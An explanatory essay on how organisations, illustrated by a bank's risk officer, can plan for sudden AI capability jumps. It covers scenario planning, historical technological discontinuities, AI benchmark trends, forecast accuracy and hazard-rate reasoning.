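# Planning for sudden technological change that could come at any time

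## What does it mean to plan for a jump that could come at any time?

Planning for sudden technological change is the part of risk management that prepares for large shifts in technology that nobody can date. The main case today is artificial intelligence. Suppose the chief risk officer of a mid-sized bank has to settle next year's budget by December. The bank's defences against intrusion and fraud work today, but a new AI model could make them obsolete in a month, in five years or never, and no adviser she can hire will narrow that range by December. Replacing the systems would cost, say, $40 million and take eighteen months. She cannot postpone the decision, because leaving the replacement out of the budget means choosing to rely on the current systems for now.

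### Jumps, tipping points and steady growth

The officer runs the bank's risk function, which identifies, measures and limits the bank's risks. For example, it sets how much a trading desk may lose in a day before it must stop trading.

The concern is a capability jump, a gain in what a technology can do that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted for the same period. If each yearly release of a program that hunts for software flaws found 10% more security holes than the last, and the next release found ten times as many, that would be a jump. Fast growth is not a jump if it follows the trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, who found that the length of task an AI system can finish alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, task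 length grows almost elevenfold in two years. The same gain in two months would be a jump, but over two years a planner could extend the trend to estimate when AI would reach a given task length.

Steady progress can still feel sudden to the bank, because a lock either holds or fails, and a tool that improves smoothly will one day become good enough to open it. But with steady progress, unlike with a jump, the officer could have scheduled the lock's replacement.

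A tipping point is a threshold past which a system changes fast and is hard to restore. A shallow lake can absorb fertiliser for years and stay clear, then turn green in a season, and cutting the fertiliser to last year's level will not clear it. Jumps and tipping points can occur separately. If a new model defeats the bank's login checks and the bank repairs them within a week, there has been a jump but the bank has not passed a tipping point. If the bank automates its payments desk year by year until nobody is left who can run it by hand, it may pass a tipping point without a jump. The bank can rely on quick repair for the login problem, but it has to spend money on protecting the payments desk before the tipping point.

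How far ahead she needs to decide depends on lead time, the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it working. Her lead time for the new systems is eighteen months. If she gets less notice of the jump than that, the systems won't be ready in time, even if she makes the right decision the day she gets the notice.

Her loss records are a weak guide to the size of the damage, because such losses probably have a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are rare but frequent enough to dominate the average. One hurricane can cost an insurer more than the previous twenty years of storms. People's heights have no such tail, so adding the tallest person in the country to a full lecture hall would hardly change the average height.

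She also faces deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the US policy research organisation RAND, uses the term for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Experts already disagree about the right model of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects each improvement to reach the market and show its effects before the next large one arrives. A rival camp expects AI systems to automate AI research inside the laboratories and compress years of progress into months before outsiders notice. Others think that hardware, data and diminishing returns will limit the pace however much AI contributes. An officer can count on some warning if she trusts the first camp, but not if she trusts the second. Another commissioned forecast is unlikely to resolve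 the question for her, since people with similar training in the same organisation disagree even when they look at the same data.

She can write scenarios. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, used to test plans, not to forecast. One scenario might be that in March a freely available model finds a working attack on the login system within hours, and the supplier needs nine weeks to fix it. Her team then works out what the bank would do in the first week and whether it could do it.

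### Likelihood times impact

Most large firms keep a risk register, a list in which staff score each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the two scores and rank the threats by the product. The method works fairly well for common losses. For example, a bank that sees thousands of card frauds a year can estimate both their likelihood and their impact well enough.

Multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score ranks a jump too low. Suppose a bank gives a likelihood score of 5 to a chance of 50 percent a year or more and a 1 to anything up to 2 percent, and an impact score of 3 to a loss of about $1 million and a 5 to anything above $100 million. A fraud ring with a 50 percent chance each year of costing the bank $1 million scores 5 × 3 = 15, while a jump with a 1 percent chance each year of costing it $1 billion scores 1 × 5 = 5. The average yearly loss is $0.5 million from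 the fraud ring and $10 million from the jump, so the fraud ring gets three times the score of a threat that costs twenty times as much on average. Much of the error comes from the top impact band, because losses of just over $100 million and $10 billion both score 5, and in a fat-tailed distribution losses in that band account for most of the average.

Better arithmetic would fix only part of this, because the 1 percent was a guess. If half the officer's team says 1 percent and the other half says 20, which might score a 4, the product is either 5 or 20. The risk then ranks near the bottom of the page or near the top, depending mostly on who filled in the form. The usual register also has no column for lead time, so a threat the bank could answer in a week can tie with one that needs eighteen months. Staff also score each row on its own, although a single strong model could worsen fraud,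 intrusion and supplier failure in the same month.

Long experience with risk does not solve the problem. Pierre Wack recalled in *Scenarios* (1985) that executives at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell often had to decide whether to stake $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling, but could not use the first descriptions of alternative futures that his planning team gave them. When making drilling decisions, they could rely on geological theory, comparable rock structures and familiar ways to spread the risk. They had no such aids for dealing with a break in the oil market, and the planners had described the uncertainty without giving them any structure on which to exercise judgement.

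### Overreaction, complacency and paralysis

Overreaction means spending, halting or restricting too much too early. The officer could rush through the $40 million purchase, ban AI tools across the bank and freeze every product launch. If the jump then takes fifteen years to arrive, the new systems will be obsolete by the time anyone needs them.

The opposite error is complacency, in which an organisation treats quiet years as evidence that it is safe. For an article published in early 1971, Dean Ammer collected the expectations of American executives, which Wack reprinted. Based on the calm 1960s, the executives thought that recessions would stay mild and that inflation would average nearly 4½ percent over the decade. The oil shock came less than three years later. Quiet years can be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that an event happens,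 given that it has not happened yet) is constant, a year without a jump leaves next year's risk unchanged.

Sarma and colleagues present both sides of whether it is worse to prepare too early or too late. Language models drafted their synthesis, and RAND researchers directed and checked it, so it is more useful as a summary of the arguments than as new evidence. The case for preparing early is that the harm from being unprepared could be severe and easy to trace to that failure, while early spending on skilled staff and on testing AI systems keeps much of its value if the change comes late. The case against starts with opportunity cost. Money set aside for a speculative event cannot go to present problems, hasty rules can severely hamper defensive uses of existing AI tools, and nobody can count the projects that never began. These losses are diffuse and delayed, so people discussing the decision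 tend to underrate them.

Critics of early preparation also object, with good reason, that the possibility of catastrophe can justify any increase in safety spending, so it doesn't help the officer choose a budget. Sarma and colleagues instead look for measures that would be useful in many futures. At the bank, practice in restoring systems from backup is an obvious candidate, because it would help whether a new model or a flooded data centre caused the failure. The officer still has to decide about the $40 million, which would be useful in only some futures.

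A third way to fail is paralysis, in which the possibility of a jump blocks ordinary decisions. The officer declines to renew a supplier's contract because the next model may make the product pointless, leaves two posts empty for the same reason, and sends back every three-year plan. She takes the jump so seriously that no lesser decision seems worth making, though from outside her inaction looks like complacency. This harms the bank whether or not a jump ever comes. *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2006) focuses on how to escape paralysis. Waiting for the experts to agree doesn't solve the problem because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the disagreement may last until events resolve it.

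### Scenario planning from Kahn to Shell

Planners first developed scenarios for nuclear war, a subject on which almost no data existed. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND analyst Herman Kahn asked readers for "an unpleasant feat of imagination", which meant thinking through how such a war might start, how the two sides might fight it and how it might end. He held that nobody could accurately calculate the chance of extreme results from a missile attack. He still used numbers, with plenty of "might" and "about" around them, because he saw no other way to communicate even a hunch with any accuracy. He also warned against planning only for what the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had called "U.S.-preferred attacks", the attacks that American planners found convenient to assume.

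Kahn left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. The institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, an early statement of the method, defines scenarios as attempts to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. They were meant to weaken "carry-over" thinking, the habit of picturing the future as the present with small changes, and to serve as artificial case histories where real cases were few. Critics had objected that only a paranoid mind could invent such plots, and that stories cut off from reality mislead. The institute answered the first objection by saying that planners are responsible for considering the many ways things can go wrong. It answered the second by saying that a scenario is not a prediction, and that critics cannot be sure a story departs from a reality nobody knows yet. This second reply proves less than it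 seems to, since it could defend any story. *The Use of Scenarios* also concedes that scenarios may do little or nothing to help with the possibilities they leave out.

Shell's planners drew on the Hudson Institute from 1967, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*. The company already had a planning system that looked six years ahead, but Wack, head of planning at Shell's French company, thought managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". Harvard Business Review (2013) reports that Shell brought in Wack, a former magazine editor, to win the attention of its most senior executives.

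Wack's first attempts failed. For France, the planners combined two uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether the state would liberalise the oil market, into four scenarios that didn't help anyone make decisions. They learned to start with what was already bound to happen. Wack compared this to heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which is certain to cause a flood downstream within days. The equivalent in the oil market was that no exporting country had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue, so those with the most oil to spare had little reason to pump as much as Western forecasts required.

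In September 1972 the team told Shell's top management to expect a supply disruption in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The team also presented a "three-miracles" scenario, which described what would have to go right for business to continue as usual. Management was impressed and adopted the method, but months later no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on it.

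In the 1973 scenarios, written before the embargo that October, Shell's planners stopped trying to predict when an oil shock would come. They simulated one before, during and after a business downturn. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, roughly the times a new oil facility takes to enter service and to pay off. They used these to measure Shell's regret, which is how much more a choice costs in a given future than the best choice for that future would have. This gave them an estimate of the cost of overreacting before they asked anyone to prepare.

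The famous Shell story supports less than people often claim. Wack directed the work and wrote his account twelve years later, with no similar firm for comparison, and he admits that the embargo convinced the managers who still doubted. He claims that Shell was ready for the event but not for its timing. Shell also had an advantage that the bank lacks, because its planners could work out from known reserves and rising demand that a break was coming, and only the date, the size and the reactions were uncertain. AI planners can watch computing power and investment grow, but experts dispute whether these will produce a jump.

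Later work at RAND took up problems of that harder kind. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed asking which actions today would serve long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. Rather than relying on a handful of stories, the researchers used computers to examine a strategy across a vast range of plausible futures, and looked for strategies that hold up in most of them and can change along the way. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that methods built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep. Sarma and colleagues apply the approach to AI and compare it with defence planning, where officials prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. They acknowledge that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, many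 of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time, and they advise starting at once with whatever an organisation can carry out quickly. An officer whose main defence has an eighteen-month lead time would therefore first fund the measures she could have working within weeks.

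## How often do capabilities jump, and do forecasters see it coming?

The officer's 1 percent was a guess, but she can check it against studies of how often past technologies jumped and how forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened. To compare jumps in different things, such as ship size and test scores, researchers usually measure how many years early each gain arrived.

In a worked example from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later an invention raises it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so the invention put the record 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a lead of more than 10 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. It also calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new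 point falls well outside it, which is a matter of judgement.

The size of a jump depends on the past trend it is compared with. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it around 400 years ahead of the trend if ships were growing by a steady amount or percentage, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was accelerating, as figures for the Royal Navy suggest. The size of a jump depends just as much on which quantity is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to carry 98 words, and a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

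### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 63 events that put at least one of them ten years or more ahead. Only ten events were both large and robust:

| Event | What jumped | Approximate lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
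| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 years |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 years |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 years |
| *Great Eastern* | Ship size | 400 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of an object | 227 years |
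| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of conduction without resistance | 140 years |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | over 100 years |

Some famous advances did not cause large jumps. Penicillin did not put the fall in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts also found no jump of that size in either of the two AI cases: the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and accuracy in the ImageNet image-recognition contest when the program AlexNet won it in 2012. For ImageNet, however, it had only two years of earlier results to compare with.

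AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32 percent of the 38 trends it studied. This figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary technology jumps, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that had jumped. Discover reported that the project offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends.

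*A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 of them, or 24 percent, had made a big jump. If closer study confirmed a third of these jumps as large and robust, 4 technologies would remain, or 8 percent. One person made all the judgements, mostly from encyclopedia entries. A reply from the AI Impacts side supports the lower estimate, since the project had studied eight of the same technologies and found jumps in only three.

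The same author turned this into a yearly rate. About 10 percent of technologies ever make a large, robust jump, and those that do have about a 1 percent chance of jumping in a given year, so a technology picked at random has a 0.1 percent chance a year. For AI, the author raised the two figures to 30 percent and 2 percent, which gives 0.6 percent a year, but admitted having no principled method for the adjustment.

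That is close to the officer's 1 percent, but these studies call a jump "large" only if it delivers a century of progress at once, and a much smaller one can put a bank in trouble. If a tool for finding security holes arrived three years early, AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate jump, although three years is twice the eighteen months the bank needs to replace its systems. Another reader of the same essay objected that progress can look continuous to the few specialists who follow it and still overwhelm everyone else. Shipbuilding may have advanced steadily in Europe, but Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns did not experience it that way. The officer is an outsider to AI research, so for her a jump is any advance that arrives sooner than her plans allow for.

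Some of the historical jumps were predictable. Grace explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919 but could not fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. Once they could, the record for the fastest crossing reflected more than a decade of gains in speed at once. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to reach the other side, so the first one to do so was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Anyone comparing the growth of rocket and aircraft speeds could have predicted this. Expert knowledge was misleading in the case of superconductors. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 a ceramic superconducted at over 90 kelvin.

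### Steps in AI's general ability

AI progress is better measured in months than in centuries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Most new records on the index are small steps. Between January 2025 and June 2026, eleven models set records, and none beat the previous best by more than 3.2 points. The largest step since GPT-4 came in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The best score rose from 130.0 to 136.6 in twelve weeks. Epoch estimates that earlier kinds of model improved by 6 points a year. At that rate, the 6.6-point gain would have taken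 a little over thirteen months, so it came between ten and eleven months early.

A forecaster in June 2024 would have been more surprised than that, because Epoch fitted its trend of 6 points a year to models released up to February 2025, including several released after the step. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet fifteen months later, the best score had risen by only 3.8 points, or about 3 points a year. The new models arrived two years ahead of that slower trend.

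However, the September model's score is uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent range runs from 133 to 138, and at the bottom of that range the model was only about three months early. Its score also lies just inside the band of normal variation that Epoch draws around the old trend, so this step alone might not count as robust in AI Impacts' terms. The next step is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, well above the band. Together, the two steps put the index about nineteen months ahead of the 6-point trend within half a year. If the bank had timed its eighteen-month replacement to finish when the old trend would have reached o1's level, it would not have started the work by the time AI actually reached that level.

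After GPT-4's release, almost a year passed before any model beat its score. The first to do so, at the end of February 2024, beat it by only 0.3 points. Less than ten months later, the record was 16 points higher.

The rate of progress changed as well as the level. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible curves by fitting each one to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Some smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data do not settle whether a sharp break occurred.

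For a plan that runs over years, the faster progress after a jump matters more than the jump itself. Since September 2024 the index has risen by about 14 points a year. By June 2026 the new trend line had reached 162, while the old one would have reached about 144. The initial jump accounts for less than 5 of those 18 points, and the faster rate accounts for the rest. The historical cases show a similar pattern. AI Impacts found that the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and 5.7 degrees a year after it. An officer who responded to the models of 2024 by moving her schedule forward once, then returned to the old rate, would have fallen behind again within a year.

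The acceleration appeared mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models on them automatically. Epoch found no acceleration on its fourth measure, an unusual programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, but that measure had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. This pattern should not reassure a bank much, because it is also easy to check whether an attack on software has succeeded.

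### Jumps in a single skill

The average score across several skills can rise smoothly even when one skill jumps. If nine skills gain 1 point each and a tenth gains 40, the average rises by only about 5, so a firm exposed to the tenth skill will learn little from the average.

Scores jumped in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that tests how efficiently a model picks up new skills. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's score came from a neutral set-up, and that it reached 99.9 percent with software designed around OpenAI's own model. The foundation's president called the result a "step change", but the foundation cautions that its closed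 puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. Nobody can express this gain in years of progress, because the test was six months old and had no settled trend. Over the same six months, the Epoch index rose by about 7 points, almost exactly in line with its trend.

Even within the index, scores differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167.

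The skill that matters most to the bank's login system is turning software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI tested this with the safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws, Astra succeeded every time, compared with 78.5 percent for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, the rate rose from 30.3 to 42.4 percent. These are OpenAI's own figures. Because the models may have seen old flaws before the test, OpenAI also built a version from flaws less than four months old.

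An earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had already taken a larger step. It was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network attack that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses to test models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Mythos, which suggests that the gain reached beyond the test. Banks and their supervisors had to deal with this jump that year. Yet Epoch's index data from September 2026 contain no score for Mythos Preview, so an officer who followed only the index would have missed the jump.

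A high average can also make models look more capable than they are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe AI capabilities as "jagged", because leading systems handle expert science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture or recover from simple mistakes in a long task. A bank that cut its payments staff because of an index score would be taking a different risk from one that ignored the attack tests, and neither risk would show up in the index.

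AI can suddenly get cheaper without becoming more capable. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in November, matches GPT-6 Astra on a separate index at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Astra was less than three months old at the time. Sol scored only 2 points higher than its predecessor, so a chart of scores shows a small step. But a criminal who pays for each attempt can now make more than six times as many on the same budget.

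### Jumps that come from the scoring

Some abrupt gains occur because a test counts only complete successes, so a modest improvement at each step can raise the score sharply. Suppose a model has to get through all 32 steps of an attack, with the same independent chance of success at each. With a 90 percent chance per step, it completes the attack about 3 percent of the time. With a 98 percent chance, it completes the attack about 52 percent of the time.

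*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called such abilities emergent, and pointed out that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the suddenness often came from the scoring, because many of the tests gave no credit for a partly correct answer. When the researchers rescored arithmetic answers by how close they were to the correct ones, performance improved smoothly as models grew.

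Schaeffer and his colleagues had a good case about measurement, but the jumps can still do harm. A thief gets nothing for completing 31 of 32 steps, so the all-or-nothing score is the realistic one for a bank. Banks can use the smooth score as a warning. If a testing body publishes the average number of steps completed as well as the number of finished attacks, a bank can see that models are getting close to finishing an attack before any model does. Aircraft range would have given a similar warning about the Atlantic speed record.

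### The record of AI forecasts

Long-range forecasts of AI have a poor reputation, and the older ones deserve it. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. More than a third put the date 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates hadn't yet passed. The study shows that these dates carried little information. It can't show whether current methods do better, since most of the predictions rested on opinion rather than measured trends.

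Large surveys have since replaced individual guesses, but their answers are too unstable for a bank to base a budget on. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. The median for the full automation of labour, a similar-sounding milestone, was 2116. Rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

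Forecasts of test scores are easier to check, because the results are known within a year or two. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best results on several benchmarks. They expected a score of about 13 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50 percent. They expected 57 percent on a broad test of academic knowledge, and models reached about 67 percent. They overestimated progress on a third benchmark, which measured whether image recognition still works when images have been deliberately tampered with.

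Experts have continued to underestimate some gains. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel about AI, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Extrapolating from a trend can also produce forecasts that are too low. Sarma and colleagues note that in December 2025 the research group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate was above the exponential trend.

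Forecast dates have also moved later. Sarma and colleagues report that as of 2025, forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for AI that passes a demanding set of tests had fallen from about fifty years away to about five, implying a date around 2030. In July 2026, the site's question list gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. This rough comparison suggests that the crowd's forecast moved about two years later while benchmark scores kept rising. Individual forecasters also sometimes move their dates later, though most revisions in recent years have been to earlier dates.

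A trend line can predict scores well over a few months. Epoch fitted its line for reasoning models to results up to June 2026. Extended to 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the line gives a score of 165.3, and Astra scored 166. But the 90 percent range for that day ran from 162 to 171, a width equal to more than seven months of progress at the current rate. A trend line also can't predict the next break. For example, the line through results up to June 2024 didn't predict how reasoning models would perform three months later.

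Bengio and colleagues, writing with guidance from more than 100 experts, do not predict whether AI progress will speed up or slow down through 2030. They consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up its own research.

A few forecasts give the probability of a jump. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a market in which people bet play money. In March 2026 its traders considered a score between 170 and 175 most likely, at 29 percent. Epoch's trend line reaches about 170 at the end of December. The traders also gave a score of 180 or more a 14 percent chance. That score would put the index almost nine months ahead of its trend, a step about as large as the one in September 2024. The 2026 result alone can't establish whether 14 percent was the right probability.

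### Why good forecasters can't settle small chances

The officer has a harder version of this problem, because her team is arguing about a chance of 1 percent or less. The average loss from a jump is $10 million a year if the yearly chance is 1 percent, but only $1 million if it is 0.1 percent. The $40 million replacement might make sense at 1 percent but seem far too expensive at 0.1 percent. She might hope to settle the matter by asking the top performers in forecasting tournaments, where people give probabilities for many events and organisers score their forecasts against the outcomes.

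The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. If one forecaster says 1 percent, another says 0.1 percent, and the event does not happen, the first scores 0.0001 and the second 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, and the second is very slightly better even if 1 percent was the right probability.

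If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1 percent gains an average of 0.00008 points per question on a rival who says 0.1 percent. On an ordinary question, a forecaster who says 70 percent gains 0.07 points on one who says 60 percent if the event happens. It would take more than 800 of the rare-event questions to gain that much on average. Tournament rankings therefore depend almost entirely on questions with probabilities in the middle of the range. Other scoring rules penalize forecasters more heavily for calling an event nearly impossible, but only if the event then happens.

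Testing estimates of rare events by waiting to see what happens takes a long time. If 100 independent events each have a 1 percent chance, there is a 37 percent chance that none occurs. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, that figure is 90 percent, so seeing none favours the lower estimate only weakly. With about 300 events, the chance of seeing none falls to about 5 percent under the 1 percent estimate, low enough to surprise someone who believed it.

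No one has 300 independent questions about jumps in AI, because one new model could settle dozens of questions in a week, and those about human-level AI may stay open for decades. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A strong tournament record is good evidence that a forecaster can tell a 60 percent chance from a 70 percent chance. The officer can use that skill for questions such as whether a model will pass a particular attack test by next summer, but it gives her almost no help in choosing between $10 million and $1 million a year.

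## What does a constant chance of a jump imply for a plan?

The officer cannot determine the yearly chance of a jump, but she can work out what any given chance would mean for an eighteen-month project. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, which means that as long as the jump has not happened, it is as likely next month as it was last month. She might try a rate of 0.2 a year, roughly what the more worried half of her team believes.

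At that rate, the chance of a jump in any one month is 0.2 divided by 12, or 1.67 percent. The chance of getting through twelve months without one is 0.9833 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 82 percent. More generally, if the hazard rate is h and she cuts a period of t years into n equal slices, the chance of no jump is (1 − ht/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e⁻ʰᵗ, where e is about 2.718. The chance of a jump within t years is therefore:

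1 − e⁻ʰᵗ

At a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of a jump is 18 percent within one year, 26 percent within eighteen months and 63 percent within five years. The one-year figure is below 20 percent because the rate applies only until the jump happens.

*Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) uses the same assumption to study fisheries that might suddenly become less productive. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so here it is five years. That average is a poor deadline, because if the officer scheduled the new systems to be ready in exactly five years, the jump would have a 63 percent chance of arriving first. Half of all waits are shorter than three and a half years, and a few very long ones pull up the average.

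If five years pass without a jump and the rate is still 0.2 per year, the chance of a jump in the next eighteen months is still 26 percent and the expected wait is still five years. A forecaster could therefore be right to say every year that the expected wait is about five years.

Quantum computing has had a forecast of this kind. *Postquantum Cryptography and the NIST Competition* (Yang, 2022) quotes the physicist Isaac Chuang, who in 2004 expected quantum computers in ten to fifteen years. It also gives experts' 2022 estimate for a machine that could break current encryption, which was again ten to fifteen years. These forecasts are consistent with a constant rate, though people often laugh at such repetition. If the expected wait had been twelve and a half years throughout, there would have been a 24 percent chance of eighteen years passing without the machine. However, a forecaster who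 knew nothing could have offered the same explanation, as could those who kept putting human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. A long enough wait without a jump does count against the forecast. At a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of twenty years without one is less than 2 percent.

### Learning from quiet years

The officer does not know the rate, so each quiet year gives her some evidence about it. Suppose half of her team says the chance of a jump is 1 percent a year and the other half says 20 percent. If she gives the two figures equal weight, her estimate for next year is 10.5 percent. Five quiet years in a row have a 95 percent chance if the lower figure is right and a 33 percent chance if the higher one is. After five such years she should favour the lower figure by almost three to one, and her estimate for the following year falls to about 6 percent.

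Statisticians often allow for every possible rate instead of just two, and describe their uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers. Its two settings are like an imaginary record in which the shape is the number of jumps and the pseudo-years are the years over which they occurred. If the officer starts with a shape of 1 and five pseudo-years, she is as confident as if she had seen one jump in five years, and her expected rate is 1/5, or 0.2 jumps a year. After five real years without a jump, the record becomes one jump in ten years, so her expected rate falls to 0.1.

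With a shape of 1 and a record of b years, the chance of a jump within the next t years is t/(b + t). Five quiet years lengthen a five-year record to ten, which lowers the chance of a jump during the eighteen months her replacement takes from 1.5/6.5, or 23 percent, to 1.5/11.5, or 13 percent, so an organisation that feels safer after those years is partly right.

How much the quiet years should reassure the officer depends on how much she knew beforehand. If her starting view was as firm as a record of four jumps in twenty years, her expected rate would also begin at 0.2 a year, but five quiet years would lower it only to 0.16. The chance of a jump within eighteen months would fall from 25 to 21 percent. She can't take much comfort from the quiet years and also claim that solid evidence supported her original estimate.

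### When the hazard is growing

This reassurance assumes that the hazard rate stays constant, but the rate may rise if the causes of a jump are growing. Suppose that computing power and investment in AI research keep rising, and that the hazard rate doubles every two years as a result. To find the chance of a jump, the officer then replaces ht in the formula with the rate added up over the whole period, a substitution that Polasky and colleagues derive in an appendix.

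She starts again with one jump in five pseudo-years. Because the rate is growing, five years without a jump are as much evidence as 13.4 such years would be at the starting rate. Her record becomes one jump in 18.4 years, which lowers her estimate of the starting rate from 0.2 to 0.054. But the rate is now 5.7 times the starting rate, so her estimate of today's rate is 0.31. Her estimate of the chance of a jump in the next eighteen months has risen from 28 to 38 percent, even after fully accounting for the five years without one.

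With this starting view, the two effects cancel if the hazard rate grows by about 22 percent a year. If it grows more slowly, each quiet year should reassure her, and if it grows faster, each one should worry her more. Her team would therefore do better to debate the growth rate than whether the past five years felt safe. To estimate that rate, they have to judge how closely the chance of a jump follows computing power. Doubling computing power need not double the hazard rate, and a bottleneck elsewhere could stop the hazard rate from growing at all.

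Years without a collapse are also little evidence of safety if the danger lies at a fixed but unknown threshold. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) analyses a resource that collapses if its reserves fall to a level the owner does not know. The owner risks collapse and learns about the threshold only when reserves reach a new low. Under a constant hazard, by contrast, the resource will eventually tip even if its stock never changes, as To (2026) points out in *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis*.

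The bank's payments desk may have a threshold like this. If eight people have been able to run it by hand for the past three years, those years are no evidence that five could. AI might have a threshold too, if a jump requires training a model with some unknown minimum amount of computing power. A year in which every laboratory trained models no larger than the last would be no evidence of what a model ten times larger could do.

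### Lead time and the order of work

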